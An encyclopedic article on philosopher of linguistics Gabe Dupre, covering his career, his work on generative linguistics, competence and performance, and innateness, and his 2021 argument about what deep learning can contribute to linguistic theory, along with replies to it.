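# Gabe Dupre: career and writings in the philosophy of linguistics

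## Education and academic posts

Gabe Dupre is a philosopher of linguistics and an assistant professor at the University of California, Davis. He took his first degree at Bristol and his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2019. He worked at UCLA, Reading and Keele before moving to Davis. According to the UC Davis staff profile *Gabe Dupre*, his research centres on the philosophical underpinnings and implications of modern linguistic theory, especially in the generative tradition that Noam Chomsky began. Most of his papers concern how linguists reason from what people say to the mental system behind it. Since 2021 he has also argued that neural networks trained on text are unlikely to reveal much about that system.

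### Philosophy of linguistics and the generative tradition

Philosophers of linguistics ask what linguistic theories are about and what sort of evidence can support them. Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, discusses physicalism, mentalism and Platonism as competing answers to the first question. Mentalism treats linguistics as a branch of psychology whose theories describe speakers' minds. Jerrold Katz argued in the 1980s for Platonism, which treats linguistics as a branch of mathematics. Michael Devitt takes the subject matter to be concrete public symbols, the sounds and marks that people exchange.

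In *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* (2021), Dupre assumes mentalism, as most linguists do. On this view, facts about child development, the brain or human evolution can count for or against a proposed grammar. A Platonist has no more reason to consult such facts than a number theorist has to study how children learn to count.

Generative linguistics is the research tradition that describes the mental rule system that produces the structures of a language. It is "generative" in the mathematical sense that a finite stock of words and rules defines an unlimited set of sentences. In *On the goals of linguistic theory*, Portelance and Jasbi (2024) say that theoretical linguistics in general aims to explain what human language is, and why. Generative linguists look for the answer in the speaker's mind. They divide the work by kind of structure. Phonologists study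 the sound system, morphologists study the make-up of words, syntacticians study how words combine into phrases and sentences, and semanticists study meaning.

*Innateness and Language*, Dupre's entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the tradition's repeated changes of theory largely to one tension. The more a theory treats as innate, the less a child has to learn, but the more evolution has to account for. Chomsky's early work, from 1957 and 1965, described each language with a large number of rules, many specific to one construction. Some rules built phrases out of simpler expressions, and others, called "transformations", reordered, combined or deleted parts of those phrases. Linguists soon concluded that this format allowed too many possible grammars for a child to search through.

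The principles and parameters theory, which became dominant in the 1980s, narrowed the search by positing universal principles plus a set of options that each child has to settle. A child who hears a few English sentences with the verb before its object can conclude that English puts the head of a phrase first, while a child learning Japanese hears the opposite order and can conclude that the head comes last. This made learning look easy, but only because all the options had to be innate, and it is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured an innate option about word order.

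In response, Chomsky's Minimalist Program of 1995 reduced the part of language assumed to be inborn. In the program's most ambitious form, the only machinery specific to language is an operation called Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. Everything else has to come from a store of basic expressions and the older systems for thought, perception and movement. Dupre thinks the program probably now counts as mainstream generative linguistics, but says its supporters still have to show that so little machinery can reproduce the explanations of the earlier theories.

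### Competence, performance and what children bring to language

All these theories describe competence, a term Chomsky introduced in a technical sense in 1965. Competence is the internal rule system that partly explains how a person acquires and uses a language, not the person's skill. Performance is actual linguistic behaviour. Competence influences it, as do memory, attention, intentions and much else.

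Dupre illustrates the difference with the word "cat". Speakers of his dialect can end it with an ordinary "t", the tongue touching the ridge behind the upper teeth, or with a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". The dialect's phonological rules allow both. Which one a speaker produces depends on who is listening, how formal the setting is and how fast the speaker is talking, and even with these fixed, some variation probably remains. A speaker who is drunk, eating, or imitating a friend's accent may produce a sound that matches neither, but the stored word is the same in all these cases.

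On the standard picture that Dupre uses, a speaker who wants to express a thought selects items from a mental lexicon, forms words from them, arranges the words in a hierarchical structure, and converts that structure into a linear sequence that the speech organs can use. Before anything is audible, the systems of speech production and motor control must also act, influenced by the speaker's aims and knowledge of the audience. Linguists theorise about the early stages of this process but can record only its end. Speech is therefore indirect evidence about competence, which is what their theories describe.

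When a grammar allows a sentence that speakers reject, a generative linguist can revise the grammar, or keep it and attribute the rejection to performance, such as the limits of memory. The second response is sometimes right. Used freely, though, it would protect any theory from any evidence, and critics have long suspected generative linguists of using it freely. In his early work, Dupre largely tries to explain when a theory may depart from the data.

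The other recurring dispute in his work is about how children acquire linguistic competence. Nativists hold that people have innate systems dedicated to acquiring language, while empiricists hold that general learning abilities, applied to experience, are enough.

Nobody in this debate still believes the mind starts as a blank slate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom Dupre treats as a leading opponent of nativism, credits infants with substantial innate abilities for recognising patterns, working out what other people think and intend, and cooperating with them, but he denies that any of these abilities exist specifically for language.

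Nativists' main argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that speakers know things about their language that they could not have learned from the speech they heard as children. Chomsky's best-known example concerns English questions. A child who hears pairs such as "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" might conclude that English speakers form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into "Is the man who tall is in the room?", a mistake that, according to Chomsky, children never make. The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so a child must represent the sentence's structure as well as its word order to apply it. Chomsky held that a person could go through much of life without hearing the sentences that would decide between the two rules. If so, children must have an innate preference for structural rules.

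Dupre considers this the most powerful argument for nativism, but he notes that even a successful version shows only that something innate guides the child. To establish nativism, nativists must also show that this innate guidance is specific to language, since empiricists can accept innate guidance of a general kind. Opponents can also contest the earlier steps by arguing that children hear more of the relevant sentences than Chomsky supposed, that general learning is more powerful than nativists assume, or that linguists have misdescribed what adults know.

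### Bristol and Los Angeles

Dupre received a BA with honours in philosophy from the University of Bristol in 2012, according to his curriculum vitae, last updated in December 2022. The Bristol philosophy department awarded him its prize in 2011 and 2012. After his BA and before his doctorate, he held three year-long fellowships: a Mellon Fellowship in 2013, a UCLA fellowship in 2015 and a UCLA dissertation fellowship in 2018. He also taught summer courses at UCLA from 2016, including two introductions to the philosophy of mind and an introduction to the philosophy of science that dealt with the "special sciences" (sciences other than basic physics).

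UCLA awarded Dupre his PhD on 14 June 2019, as the philosophy department announced in *Congratulations Gabriel Dupre*. Sam Cumming chaired the dissertation committee, whose other members were David Kaplan, Josh Armstrong and Sheldon Smith of UCLA and Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science at the University of Pennsylvania. The dissertation's title, *Ways in the Studies of Words: The Methodology and Epistemology of Linguistic Science*, plays on that of Paul Grice's *Studies in the Way of Words*, a classic of the philosophy of language.

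The dissertation starts from the problem of competence and performance. Linguists want to understand the psychological system responsible for our linguistic abilities, but that system is complex and sits inside a larger, equally messy one, so the observations it produces rarely fit neat generalisations. Dupre follows the dispute over how far a theory may depart from these observations through syntax, semantics and language acquisition. In each field, he finds that one side wants theories to stay close to the observations, even if this makes them complicated and piecemeal. The other side wants abstract theories that unify and explain more, and accepts that they will seem to get some of the facts wrong.

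Dupre sides with neither, at least where each is meant to exclude the other. Drawing on contemporary philosophy of science, he proposes that linguists work with several representations of the same system, each inadequate in some respect, that together can account for the phenomena. An obvious worry is that a linguist with several models can excuse the failure of any one by pointing to another, so a pluralist needs some rule for deciding which combinations of models are good.

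In "Linguistics and the Explanatory Economy", Dupre proposes judging models partly by how well they complement one another in the data they cover. The essay won him the department's first Logic and Language Prize in August 2019, two months after his doctorate. The department announced the award in *Congratulations to the Inaugural Logic and Language Prize Winner Gabriel Dupre* (2019). The prize is open to essays and finished dissertation chapters in logic and in the philosophy of logic or language. It honours Rudolf Carnap and David Kaplan, who was a member of Dupre's committee. Dupre's curriculum vitae lists it as the Suppes Prize in Logic and Language, worth $1,000.

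The essay came out in the journal *Synthese* the same year, and Dupre soon published on the dissertation's other subjects too. A 2020 paper defends idealisation in semantics, and *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny* (2021) addresses the dispute between nativists and empiricists over language acquisition.

### Reading, Keele and Davis

Dupre stayed at UCLA as a lecturer in 2019. That autumn he taught a course on the philosophy of perception and the department's course on major philosophers of the twentieth century. He devoted the latter to Chomsky, under the title "Noam Chomsky: Mind, Language, Politics". UCLA gave him its Non-Senate Faculty Award in 2020.

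By then he had moved to the University of Reading as a teaching fellow. One of his spring courses there was on colour, and the other, "Speech Attacks", was on bullshit, lies and propaganda. In the summer of 2020 he taught "Mental Machines". The title may refer to the computational theory of mind, the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, which has been standard material in the philosophy of psychology for decades. It could equally reflect the beginning of his interest in artificial intelligence, since the earliest talk on machine learning in his curriculum vitae followed only months later.

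The longest of these early posts was at Keele University in Staffordshire, where he held a three-year Leverhulme Early Career Research Fellowship. On his Keele staff page, he described his work as showing how a correct account of linguistic method can inform traditional debates about language, mind and science. Five of the eight journal articles in his curriculum vitae appeared in 2021 and 2022, including the paper on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples). He had presented that paper's question to a Keele audience in February 2021, in a Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, "(What) Can Machine Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?". He taught his Chomsky course again in spring 2022.

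He also organised a lecture series on the philosophy of linguistics at Keele in 2021 and a conference there on 29 and 30 June 2023, which he advertised to linguists in *Philosophy And/Of Linguistics* (2023). The conference was about the relevance of philosophy and modern linguistic theory to each other. Its eight listed speakers included Robyn Carston of University College London, Terje Lohndal of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Una Stojnić of Princeton, and Dupre.

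The date of his move to Davis is slightly uncertain. UC Davis announces that he "will join" the philosophy department in 2024, after three years at Keele, but dates his Leverhulme fellowship to 2020–2023, as does his curriculum vitae. These dates are compatible, since he was teaching at Reading in the summer of 2020 and three full years at Keele from that autumn would have ended in autumn 2023, some months before a 2024 start at Davis. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, now gives his location as Davis.

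At Davis he has been co-editing the Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Linguistics. The department notes that his research has turned towards morphology and phonology, which philosophers have traditionally discussed much less than syntax and meaning.

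## What linguistics studies and how it should proceed

### The explanatory economy

Critics of generative linguistics have long objected to its distinction between competence and performance. William Labov wrote in 1971 that the distinction served mainly to exclude inconvenient data, and in 2016 Paul Ibbotson and Michael Tomasello called the idea that performance masks competence "pretty much unfalsifiable". Some of Chomsky's remarks invite this criticism, such as his praise of Galileo for his willingness to say that when data refute a theory, the data are probably wrong. Dupre argues in *Linguistics and the explanatory economy* (2019) that whether linguists may set data aside depends on whether anyone else can explain them.

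Almost everyone rejects the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked" on first hearing, yet ordinary rules of English produce it. English speakers can turn "The dog chased the cat" into the phrase "the cat the dog chased", and any theory of English must allow this. Taking the same step twice yields the sentence about the mouse. Rather than add a rule limiting the number of embeddings, generative linguists call the sentence grammatical, meaning that the speaker's internal rules generate it, even though speakers find it unacceptable.

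On Dupre's account, a linguist who does this takes on an "explanatory debt". A theory of grammar seemed to be what should explain the rejection, so if it doesn't, a theory of some other part of the mind must. George Miller and Chomsky offered such an explanation in 1963. A machine that reads from left to right might hold each noun phrase in memory until it finds the matching verb. By the time it reached "chased", it would be holding three: the mouse, the cat and the dog. If people process sentences this way and cannot hold that many, they will fail to understand the sentence whatever their grammar allows. Psychologists can test this explanation separately, and if people turn out to process sentences in some other way, the rejection will again need explaining.

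Dupre asks how well several compatible theories explain the evidence together, whereas philosophers of science from Karl Popper to today's Bayesians have mostly asked how well each theory fits it alone. If two grammars explain about equally many facts, but a theory of memory accounts for the exceptions to only one of them, that grammar is better supported. The theory that accounts for the exceptions must describe a different system from the one the grammar describes. A linguist who thinks that every branch in a sentence's structure divides in two cannot use explanations from a rival who allows three-way branching, because they disagree about how sentences are structured.

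Dupre also uses this idea to defend the Minimalist Program. Shalom Lappin and colleagues argued in 2000 that linguists had been unscientific in adopting it, because it predicted and explained no more than its predecessor. Dupre replies that even if this is true, biologists have a better chance of explaining the little that the program treats as innate.

Echo questions are a harder case. English speakers normally move a question word to the front, as in "What will Xian buy?", and on the standard generative account they must. Yet someone who missed the end of a remark can ask "Xian will buy what?". Linguists have proposed several repairs, and Dupre finds a problem with each. One proposal treats the echo question as grammatically a statement, but then question words can occur in statements, and linguists can no longer explain why people say "Abdul wonders who bought a car" but not "Abdul believes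 who bought a car". Another adds a special silent element that makes movement unnecessary, but linguists would have invented it for this one purpose, and Dupre knows of no language in which people pronounce it.

He suggests leaving echo questions to usage-based linguists such as Tomasello and Adele Goldberg, who think children build up a language by generalising from what they hear. Echo questions should be easy to learn this way because people use them in a narrow range of situations and for an obvious purpose. Recordings of adults talking to children could test the suggestion. If the recordings contain plenty of varied echo questions, children could have learned them as exceptions, but if such questions are rare, generative linguists may have to change their grammar after all.

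Usage-based linguists are unlikely to welcome this division of labour. They think that whatever explains idioms and exceptions also explains the rest of grammar, so they see no innate core to supplement. Dupre answers that speakers have firm judgements about constructions they have almost never heard. For example, they accept "Which books did you read and tell your friends about?" and reject "Which books did you read and tell your friends about movies?", and he doubts that anyone could learn the difference by generalising from experience.

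A bigger problem, I think most readers will feel, is that nobody knows when a debt falls due.

He requires a reasonable prospect of repayment, and he lists signs that a debt is large: the anomaly keeps recurring, appears in varied circumstances, or conflicts with an assumption on which much of the theory rests. He admits that these signs are vague and gives no general rule for when an outstanding debt becomes a counterexample. A determined linguist could therefore keep taking on debts for a long time. Dupre does rule out simply putting aside data that refute an attractive idea, as Chomsky once described doing. Linguists who do that without asking who else could explain the data deserve the critics' complaint.

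### Why linguists have to be realists

In *Realism and Observation*, Dupre (2022) argues that "detachability" fails for generative linguistics. Detachability is the assumption that one can use a theory without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. Many philosophers of science think this is possible. The best-known version of their view is Bas van Fraassen's, which holds that science aims only to fit what people can observe. These anti-realists do not want to side with people who reject vaccines or deny climate change, so they endorse scientists' methods and predictions and withhold belief only from claims about the unobservable.

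His main example is the rule that English statements need a pronounced subject. "I am hungry" is fine and "am hungry" is not, whereas Spanish speakers can say either "Yo tengo hambre" or just "Tengo hambre". The rule also explains why English speakers say "It's raining", with an "it" that refers to nothing, while Spanish speakers can say "Llueve". But English speakers do say "Hated it" and "Missed me". Linguists keep the rule and attribute these remarks to speakers' wish to be brief when the subject is obvious.

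Linguists count "Tengo hambre" as evidence about Spanish grammar, but do not count "Missed me" as evidence against their rule that English sentences need a subject. The justification is that they believe the speaker's grammar causes the missing subject in Spanish, while something else causes it in English. These causes are unobservable, so an anti-realist cannot appeal to them. Dupre concludes that an anti-realist cannot make sense of how linguists choose their evidence.

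Dupre rejects the answer an anti-realist might give, that linguists sort the data only to predict better, because linguists often forgo predictions they could easily make. The computer scientist Peter Norvig has suggested replacing the rule about subjects with a statement of probabilities, which would fit English speech more closely. Generative linguists decline because this would complicate the grammar, and children have to acquire a grammar from limited experience. Linguists also don't always favour the data that best predict behaviour. "Eliise and myself request your attendance" breaks the rules for words like "myself", yet it reliably sounds better than "After the boss ran the company went bankrupt", which breaks none.

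Linguists need some general assumptions about the linguistic system before they start, for example that no rule of syntax depends on counting, and they can revise these as their theories succeed or fail. They do not need to believe a complete grammar at that stage, since they would then have nothing to test.

The easiest way to escape the argument is to reject generative linguistics, as many linguists do, because someone who thinks the sorting is illegitimate need not make sense of it. Dupre argues here that scientists face the same problem whenever they study one part of a complex system and can neither isolate it nor hold the other parts steady, rather than defending the generative approach at length.

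Developmental psychologists are in this position. In a standard test, a child watches a doll put a toy in a box and leave, and then another doll moves the toy to a basket. When asked where the first doll will look, three-year-olds tend to say the basket and five-year-olds the box. Some psychologists infer that the younger children do not yet understand false beliefs. Others think they do, but fail the test because of limits on language, memory or attention. To choose between these explanations, psychologists have to decide what unobservable process the answers reflect. Dupre expects to find similar cases in ecology, but accepts that they may be less common in largely experimental sciences such as particle physics.

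### Thoughts and words

Some philosophers hold that people think in an inner code with a structure like that of a language. In the simplest version of this view, the code is a natural language such as English, and having a thought is producing an expression of that language in the mind. Few philosophers or psychologists have accepted this version. In *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought*, Dupre (2020) argues that the traditional objections to it assume a picture of language largely inconsistent with current linguistic theory. He then raises a new challenge to the view and asks what would have to be true for its supporters to meet it.

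The examples in Dupre's work on method raise a difficulty for the view that thoughts are expressions the grammar generates. People understand "Eliise and myself request your attendance", for instance, although, on the standard account, their grammar does not generate it, so it is unclear what thought the listener has. A supporter of the view could reply that the listener mentally corrects the sentence to "Eliise and I request your attendance", but would then have to explain how people understand the original well enough to correct it.

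"Reference and Morphology" (2022) concerns a different assumption about language. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, most analytic philosophers think people can refer to things chiefly because they acquire words from other speakers. For example, people today can talk about Aristotle because a chain of speakers has passed on his name. This account treats words as stable pairings of sound and meaning that people combine to build what they say. Dupre grants that the idea is intuitive and has a distinguished history, but contrasts it with more recent approaches.

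English gives some reason to doubt that speakers store each word as a pairing of sound and meaning. The past tense of "go" is "went", which sounds nothing like it, and the "do" in "I do not run" is there only to carry the tense. If speakers store sounds and meanings separately and match them while assembling a sentence, philosophers need to explain exactly what one speaker passes to the next. Names fit the traditional account best, since "Aristotle" keeps roughly the same form wherever it appears.

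Dupre's other writings include the article "Idealisation in semantics", the commentary "Linguistic structure and the languages-of-thought", and the book chapters "Balancing Evolution and Acquisition in Theoretical Linguistics" (2022) and "Theory Interpretation and Observation".

### What it means for language to be innate

Every trait depends on both the organism and its surroundings, so asking which of them causes language does not settle whether language is innate. In *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, Dupre instead asks where a trait's structure comes from. He defines a trait as innate to the extent that one can explain its structure without saying that the organism extracted information from its surroundings. Innateness therefore comes in degrees, and an innate trait can still need an outside trigger.

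He illustrates the definition with two imaginary machines that receive strings of letters. One finds patterns and reproduces them, so it returns "ababab" when given "ababab". The other repeats the first letter, so it produces a string of a's whether it receives "ababab" or "all the king's horses". The input causes the output in both cases, but only the pattern-finder's output reflects the structure of its input. The repeating machine has only 26 possible outputs, and any match between its output and its input is accidental.

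The definition has the awkward consequence that some effects of brain injury seem to count as innate. An injury can make a person aggressive and indifferent to others, and these traits do not resemble the injury. Dupre replies that it depends on what one wants to explain. The injury explains why this person became sociopathic and others did not, so having the condition is not innate. But the organisation of the brain explains why the damage led to aggression rather than placid generosity, and to that extent the condition's character is innate. Dupre could avoid even this result by requiring innate traits to be products of natural selection for their function, but he declines because researchers disagree about whether language is such a product, and he thinks the question should not be settled by definition.

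This definition makes pure nativism and pure empiricism about language factual claims, and Dupre rejects both. He uses the poverty of the stimulus argument against pure empiricism. He challenges pure nativism by pointing to rules that hold only some of the time. English speakers say both "I gave Maria the ball" and "I gave the ball to Maria", but they say "The water gave Maria typhoid" and not "The water gave typhoid to Maria". Similarly, they say "I sacrificed a lamb to God" but not "I sacrificed God a lamb". Children master these restrictions, although no simple rule covers them.

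Dupre draws on the linguist Charles Yang's account of how they do it. According to Yang's Tolerance Principle, a child adopts a rule only if

*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*,

where *N* is the number of cases to which the rule could apply and *e* is the number of known exceptions. A rule covering 100 words can survive 21 exceptions, and one covering 1,000 words can survive 144. When a rule has too many exceptions, the child divides the cases into narrower classes and tries again. For the sentences about giving, one such class consists of verbs that describe causing someone to possess something.

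The principle explains some puzzling facts. Only about 4 per cent of German nouns form their plural with "-s", yet German speakers typically use it for new and borrowed words. On Yang's account, narrower rules already cover most other nouns, so few exceptions to "-s" remain. Young children often use irregular verbs correctly before they start saying "taked" and "breaked". At first they know few verbs, many of them irregular, and they don't have enough evidence for a general rule until they learn more regular ones.

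If Yang is right, children track how often patterns occur in what they hear, as empiricists say. A pure nativist could still posit an innate option for every small class of verbs. Dupre thinks this would make too much innate, but he does not claim that it is impossible. He makes a stronger claim against pure empiricism, which he argues cannot work.

He also sees the two camps converging, because empiricists such as Nick Chater now describe learning as a search through a space of hypotheses given in advance. Dupre counts that space as innate knowledge specific to language, but this does not seem to follow. If the space contained every pattern that a general-purpose learner could represent, it would not be specific to language, and an empiricist could accept it without conceding anything.

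### Public symbols and subsymbolic minds

Supporters of subsymbolic theories hold that thinking works through patterns of activation in networks rather than rules applied to symbols. In a symbolic system, the thought of a cup of coffee and the thought of a pot of coffee contain the same symbol for coffee. In the kind of network Paul Smolensky described in 1991, the two states resemble each other but need not share a part that represents coffee.

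Language is difficult for these theories because its rules seem to need symbols that recur unchanged. English speakers put "not" after an auxiliary verb, as in "I could not run", but add "do" when there is only an ordinary verb, as in "I did not run". They do this even in long, unfamiliar sentences and when the two kinds of verb sound alike. A cannery worker can say "I do not can tuna", but not "I can not tuna". A network that responds to similarity may imitate this rule closely, but it is not guaranteed to treat the next case the same way. One early network appeared to have learned the English past tense, but when researchers tested it on unusual verbs, it gave "leefloag" as the past tense of "smeej".

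The philosopher Andy Clark has proposed a solution in which the symbols of language are public objects, and a subsymbolic mind uses them as tools without containing anything like them. He cites chimpanzees that learned to associate one symbol with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. They could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, because the symbols drew their attention to relations they would otherwise have missed.

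In *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind* (2022), Dupre objects that learners can use structure in their surroundings only if they can detect it. Sound waves do not obviously contain verbs or clauses. Michael Devitt thinks they can have grammatical properties through their relations to speakers and to other expressions, and Dupre grants this for the sake of argument. But nothing audible distinguishes auxiliary verbs from ordinary ones, so a child who can tell them apart must already be classifying words in the way Clark hoped to explain.

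Dupre's clearest example is a mistake that children make. In the 1990s Rosalind Thornton and Stephen Crain found that about a third of the English-speaking children they tested asked questions such as "Who do you think who is in the box?", where adults say "Who do you think is in the box?".

On the generative account, "who" starts in both questions as the subject of the inner clause, roughly "you think who is in the box". It then moves to the front edge of the inner clause, and from there to the front of the whole sentence. Adult English speakers pronounce it only in the last of these three positions, while the children also pronounce it in the second. German has questions like the children's, so the children are using an option that human languages allow.

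English-speaking adults do not ask such questions, so the children cannot have copied them. Devitt's view does not explain them either, because he takes public linguistic structure to depend on convention, and the convention in English is to leave out the second "who". Dupre concludes that children project structure onto what they hear. To produce the question, a child must represent an inner clause, a position at its edge, and a word that can occur in more than one place.

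A usage-based linguist could offer a simpler explanation. Children often hear both "Who do you think...?" and "Who is in the box?", and may join them. Dupre says the mistake is not random, but joining familiar pieces would not be random either. His other example, "Who do you think who Cookie Monster likes?", fits this explanation less well, since nobody asks "Who Cookie Monster likes?", but children could have heard those words in a sentence such as "I know who Cookie Monster likes". The example would be stronger with evidence that children avoid other mistakes that joining pieces would produce.

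Clark also appeals to "bootstrapping", in which children use what they already know to learn something that experience alone would not teach them. The psychologist Lila Gleitman showed how grammar can help children learn the meanings of verbs. A child who hears both "Arturo broke the window" and "The window broke" can infer that "break" describes a change in the window, because "punch" does not allow the second pattern. Dupre accepts such accounts, but points out that the child in this example works out a meaning from sentence structure they already recognise, whereas a child acquiring grammar still has to find that structure.

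Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater reject the starting point, that speakers' competence is a system of rules. They deny that "Bulldogs bulldogs bulldogs fight fight fight" is an English sentence, although the usual rule for forming relative clauses generates it. Dupre replies that anyone who accepts the rule must accept the sentence, however odd it sounds, unless they add a special restriction. This reply will persuade only people who already think that linguists should describe competence and not just behaviour. His conclusion also leaves open whether a network could acquire a grammar by developing recurring symbols and rules, because he would count the result as a symbolic system built out of a network.

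## The 2021 argument about deep learning and the replies to it

### How Dupre came to the subject

The earliest dated evidence of Dupre's interest in machine learning is from February 2021, when he gave his Keele lecture and submitted his paper on deep learning to *Minds and Machines*, which published it on 10 September.

Dupre gives no personal reason for taking up the subject. Publicity may have influenced him, since OpenAI had announced the language model GPT-3 the year before and he mentions the international press coverage. But the paper also follows from his work on linguistic method. It cites "Realism and Observation", then forthcoming, for the claim that scientists use observations as clues to an underlying reality, and it returns to echo questions. I suspect he saw language models as a new case of a problem he was already working on.

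Dupre's main example is GPT-3, which is long out of date. But his argument doesn't rely on GPT-3's mistakes, so a newer model's better performance doesn't by itself refute the argument. He supposes that GPT-3 never produces an unacceptable sentence and could in principle produce any acceptable one, and argues that linguists would still learn little from it about competence.

### Opening up a network

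Until about the 1980s, engineers built language-processing systems largely out of rules that linguists had written. Dupre examines a proposal that linguists should instead learn from the systems engineers build.

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit transforms the signals it receives from the previous layer and passes the result on. To train a network to translate, engineers might use paired English and French sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. They compare the network's output with the correct translation and adjust the connections between units to make the correct one more likely. After enough rounds, the network translates well, although nobody has specified the steps for getting from one language to the other.

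Linguists learn no more from a network's good translations alone than from a bilingual person's. The hope is that the steps between input and output will be informative. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman and others analysed which units in small networks responded to which inputs, and found groupings that resembled grammatical classes. If researchers could do the same with large networks, they might use the results to settle disputes among linguists.

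Dupre's example of such a dispute concerns the sentences "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly". They look alike, but Mikhail does the wanting in the first, and nobody does any "seeming" in the second. Generative linguists traditionally gave them different structures. In the first, "read" has a silent subject that refers back to Mikhail. In the second, "Mikhail" starts out as the subject of "read" and moves to the front. One reason for the distinction is that English speakers can say "It seems Mikhail reads regularly" but not "It wants Mikhail reads regularly". Norbert Hornstein argued in 1999 that both sentences involve movement, which would make some of the traditional account's mechanisms unnecessary.

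A linguist who could not decide might train a network on ordinary text and check whether it processes the two sentences the same way. If it did, that would seem to favour Hornstein.

Dupre thinks this idea is reasonable on its face. A machine that solves a problem people also solve shows that its method can work, and cognitive scientists have often then asked whether people use the same method. He contrasts this with flight, where engineers found rigid wings easier to build than flapping ones and no longer needed to consult biologists. In effect, he argues that language is more like flight than it seems.

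### Two functions

Dupre starts by distinguishing two functions. He calls the set of acceptable strings of English P, and a function that generates it *fPerf*. He calls the set of structures that a speaker's grammar generates C, and the function that generates those *fComp*. A successful language model has learned some version of *fPerf*, but linguists are looking for *fComp*.

Engineers count any procedure that produces the right strings as a success, just as a shopkeeper doesn't care whether a calculator multiplies by repeated addition or by looking up a table. Linguists want to identify the particular procedure that speakers have.

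They also differ in their inputs and outputs. *fComp* takes the smallest meaningful units of language and produces structures that other mental systems can interpret or turn into speech. Researchers can't observe these inputs or outputs, so they can't collect examples to train a network on.

Dupre argues that this matters because speech departs from competence in systematic ways, as well as through noise such as people saying "um", repeating themselves or talking with their mouths full. Networks are good at filtering out noise, so if that were the only difference, a network might arrive at something close to *fComp*.

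Speech contains patterns that the grammar might not generate. Besides echo questions, Dupre lists "To whom shall I address the letter?", "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier" and "Holmes knows, while Watson merely suspects, that the butler did it". He would often rather treat such patterns as "learned exceptions", which speakers pick up separately, than complicate the grammar to cover them. Nothing in a text marks them as exceptions, so a network is likely to treat them as part of the general system.

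Speakers also leave some structure unpronounced. In "The team that the millionaire bought lost", the millionaire bought the team, and the team lost. On the standard generative account, the underlying structure contains "the team" twice, once as the object of "bought" and once as the subject of "lost", and speakers pronounce only one copy. Many generative linguists now think that something similar happens in every sentence, because the subject starts inside the verb phrase and moves out of it. A network could predict text well without representing the silent copies.

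Finally, linguists use evidence from children, brains and other languages to judge a grammar, but this evidence is not used in training. They may reject a rule, for example, because no other language has anything like it. So even if a network treated the two sentences about Mikhail alike, a linguist might have good reasons to treat them differently.

One objection is that children, too, hear only speech. Dupre accepts that a machine could in principle acquire human competence from the same input, since children do. He doubts that engineers will build one, because they use general learning methods and are satisfied once the output is good. Children, on the generative view, start with innate structures specific to language. The argument therefore depends on nativism as well as on the difference between competence and performance. If general learning is enough for children, the fact that networks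 learn only from text is a much weaker reason to expect them to acquire something other than human competence.

### How much the argument rules out

Dupre claims only that there is no particular reason to expect a network to arrive at the human grammar, not that one never could. His conclusion also depends on mainstream generative proposals being on the right track. Some rival theories, such as construction grammar and Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, keep grammatical structure much closer to what people say. Their supporters mostly accept some distinction between competence and performance but think the gap is smaller. Dupre is "willing to bet" that it is large, but does not try to prove it in this paper.

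The conclusion also concerns an abstract description of adult competence, so networks might still help explain how the brain carries out linguistic computations or how children acquire language. For example, once linguists have described what adults know, researchers could use networks to test how much of it a child could learn from experience. Dupre adds that comparing networks with children is uncertain too, because machines typically need far more data.

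This concession may be larger than it looks, because Dupre thinks that whether children could learn a grammar is evidence for or against it. If linguists can use networks to show that one proposed grammar is easier to learn than another, that would help them choose between the two, and he says in a footnote that he is open to this. He still rejects the direct inference from how a network performs a task to how people perform it.

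### Language outside the head

One reply to Dupre is that linguists can use language models to study something other than the mind. *Modelling Language using Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2024) proposes that linguists treat a language model as a scientific model of a public language, meaning the language a community shares. A scientific model in this sense is a stand-in that researchers study to learn about something else. It is not a theory, so linguists would still have to explain what they found.

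Grindrod sets out Dupre's argument along with others, and grants that they have "a great deal of plausibility" if linguistics is about mental processes. But he thinks linguists can study language as a mental, social or abstract object without choosing just one. Sociolinguists already study how dialects interact with each other and with social life, which is hard to describe as the study of one speaker's internal system.

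This proposal is compatible with the 2021 paper, which assumes mentalism and makes no claims about languages understood in other ways. Learned exceptions, for instance, are no longer a problem under it, because "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier" is part of public English whatever speakers' grammars generate. But the proposal does not help settle the original dispute, because Hornstein's claim is about the structure speakers build in their minds, and a model of public English could not show he was right.

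Grindrod does challenge one step of Dupre's argument directly. He reads Dupre as doubting that a system trained to predict text could recover hierarchical structure, and cites work from 2020 in which Christopher Manning and colleagues extracted grammatical relations between words from a network's internal states. That result is a problem for the view that networks represent sentences only as strings. It is less of a problem for Dupre, because his examples are silent copies and hidden movement, and linguists who reject both can still agree about which noun is the subject of which verb.

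### Whether networks and speakers find the same solution

Other replies defend the use of networks to study the mind itself. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a chapter for the Oxford handbook that Dupre is co-editing, Millière argues that it may be premature to dismiss language models by appealing to the distinction between competence and performance. Researchers can control what a network learns from. They can also change its internal states and see how the output changes, which helps them tell the states that produce a behaviour from those that merely accompany it.

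Millière thinks that such experiments could constrain hypotheses about both acquisition and competence, although he calls the available evidence tentative. Dupre had already allowed for the claim about acquisition. The claim about competence needs a further premise, because an experimenter might discover exactly how a network chooses between "is" and "are" and still have no reason to think that people choose in the same way.

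Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, try to give that reason. They borrow a principle from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who argue that the harder a problem is, the fewer solutions it has. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, so two sorting programs may have little in common. Vision has to meet many demands at once, and networks trained to recognise objects turned out to resemble the primate visual system, with edge detectors in their early layers. Futrell and Mahowald expect some similar convergence for language.

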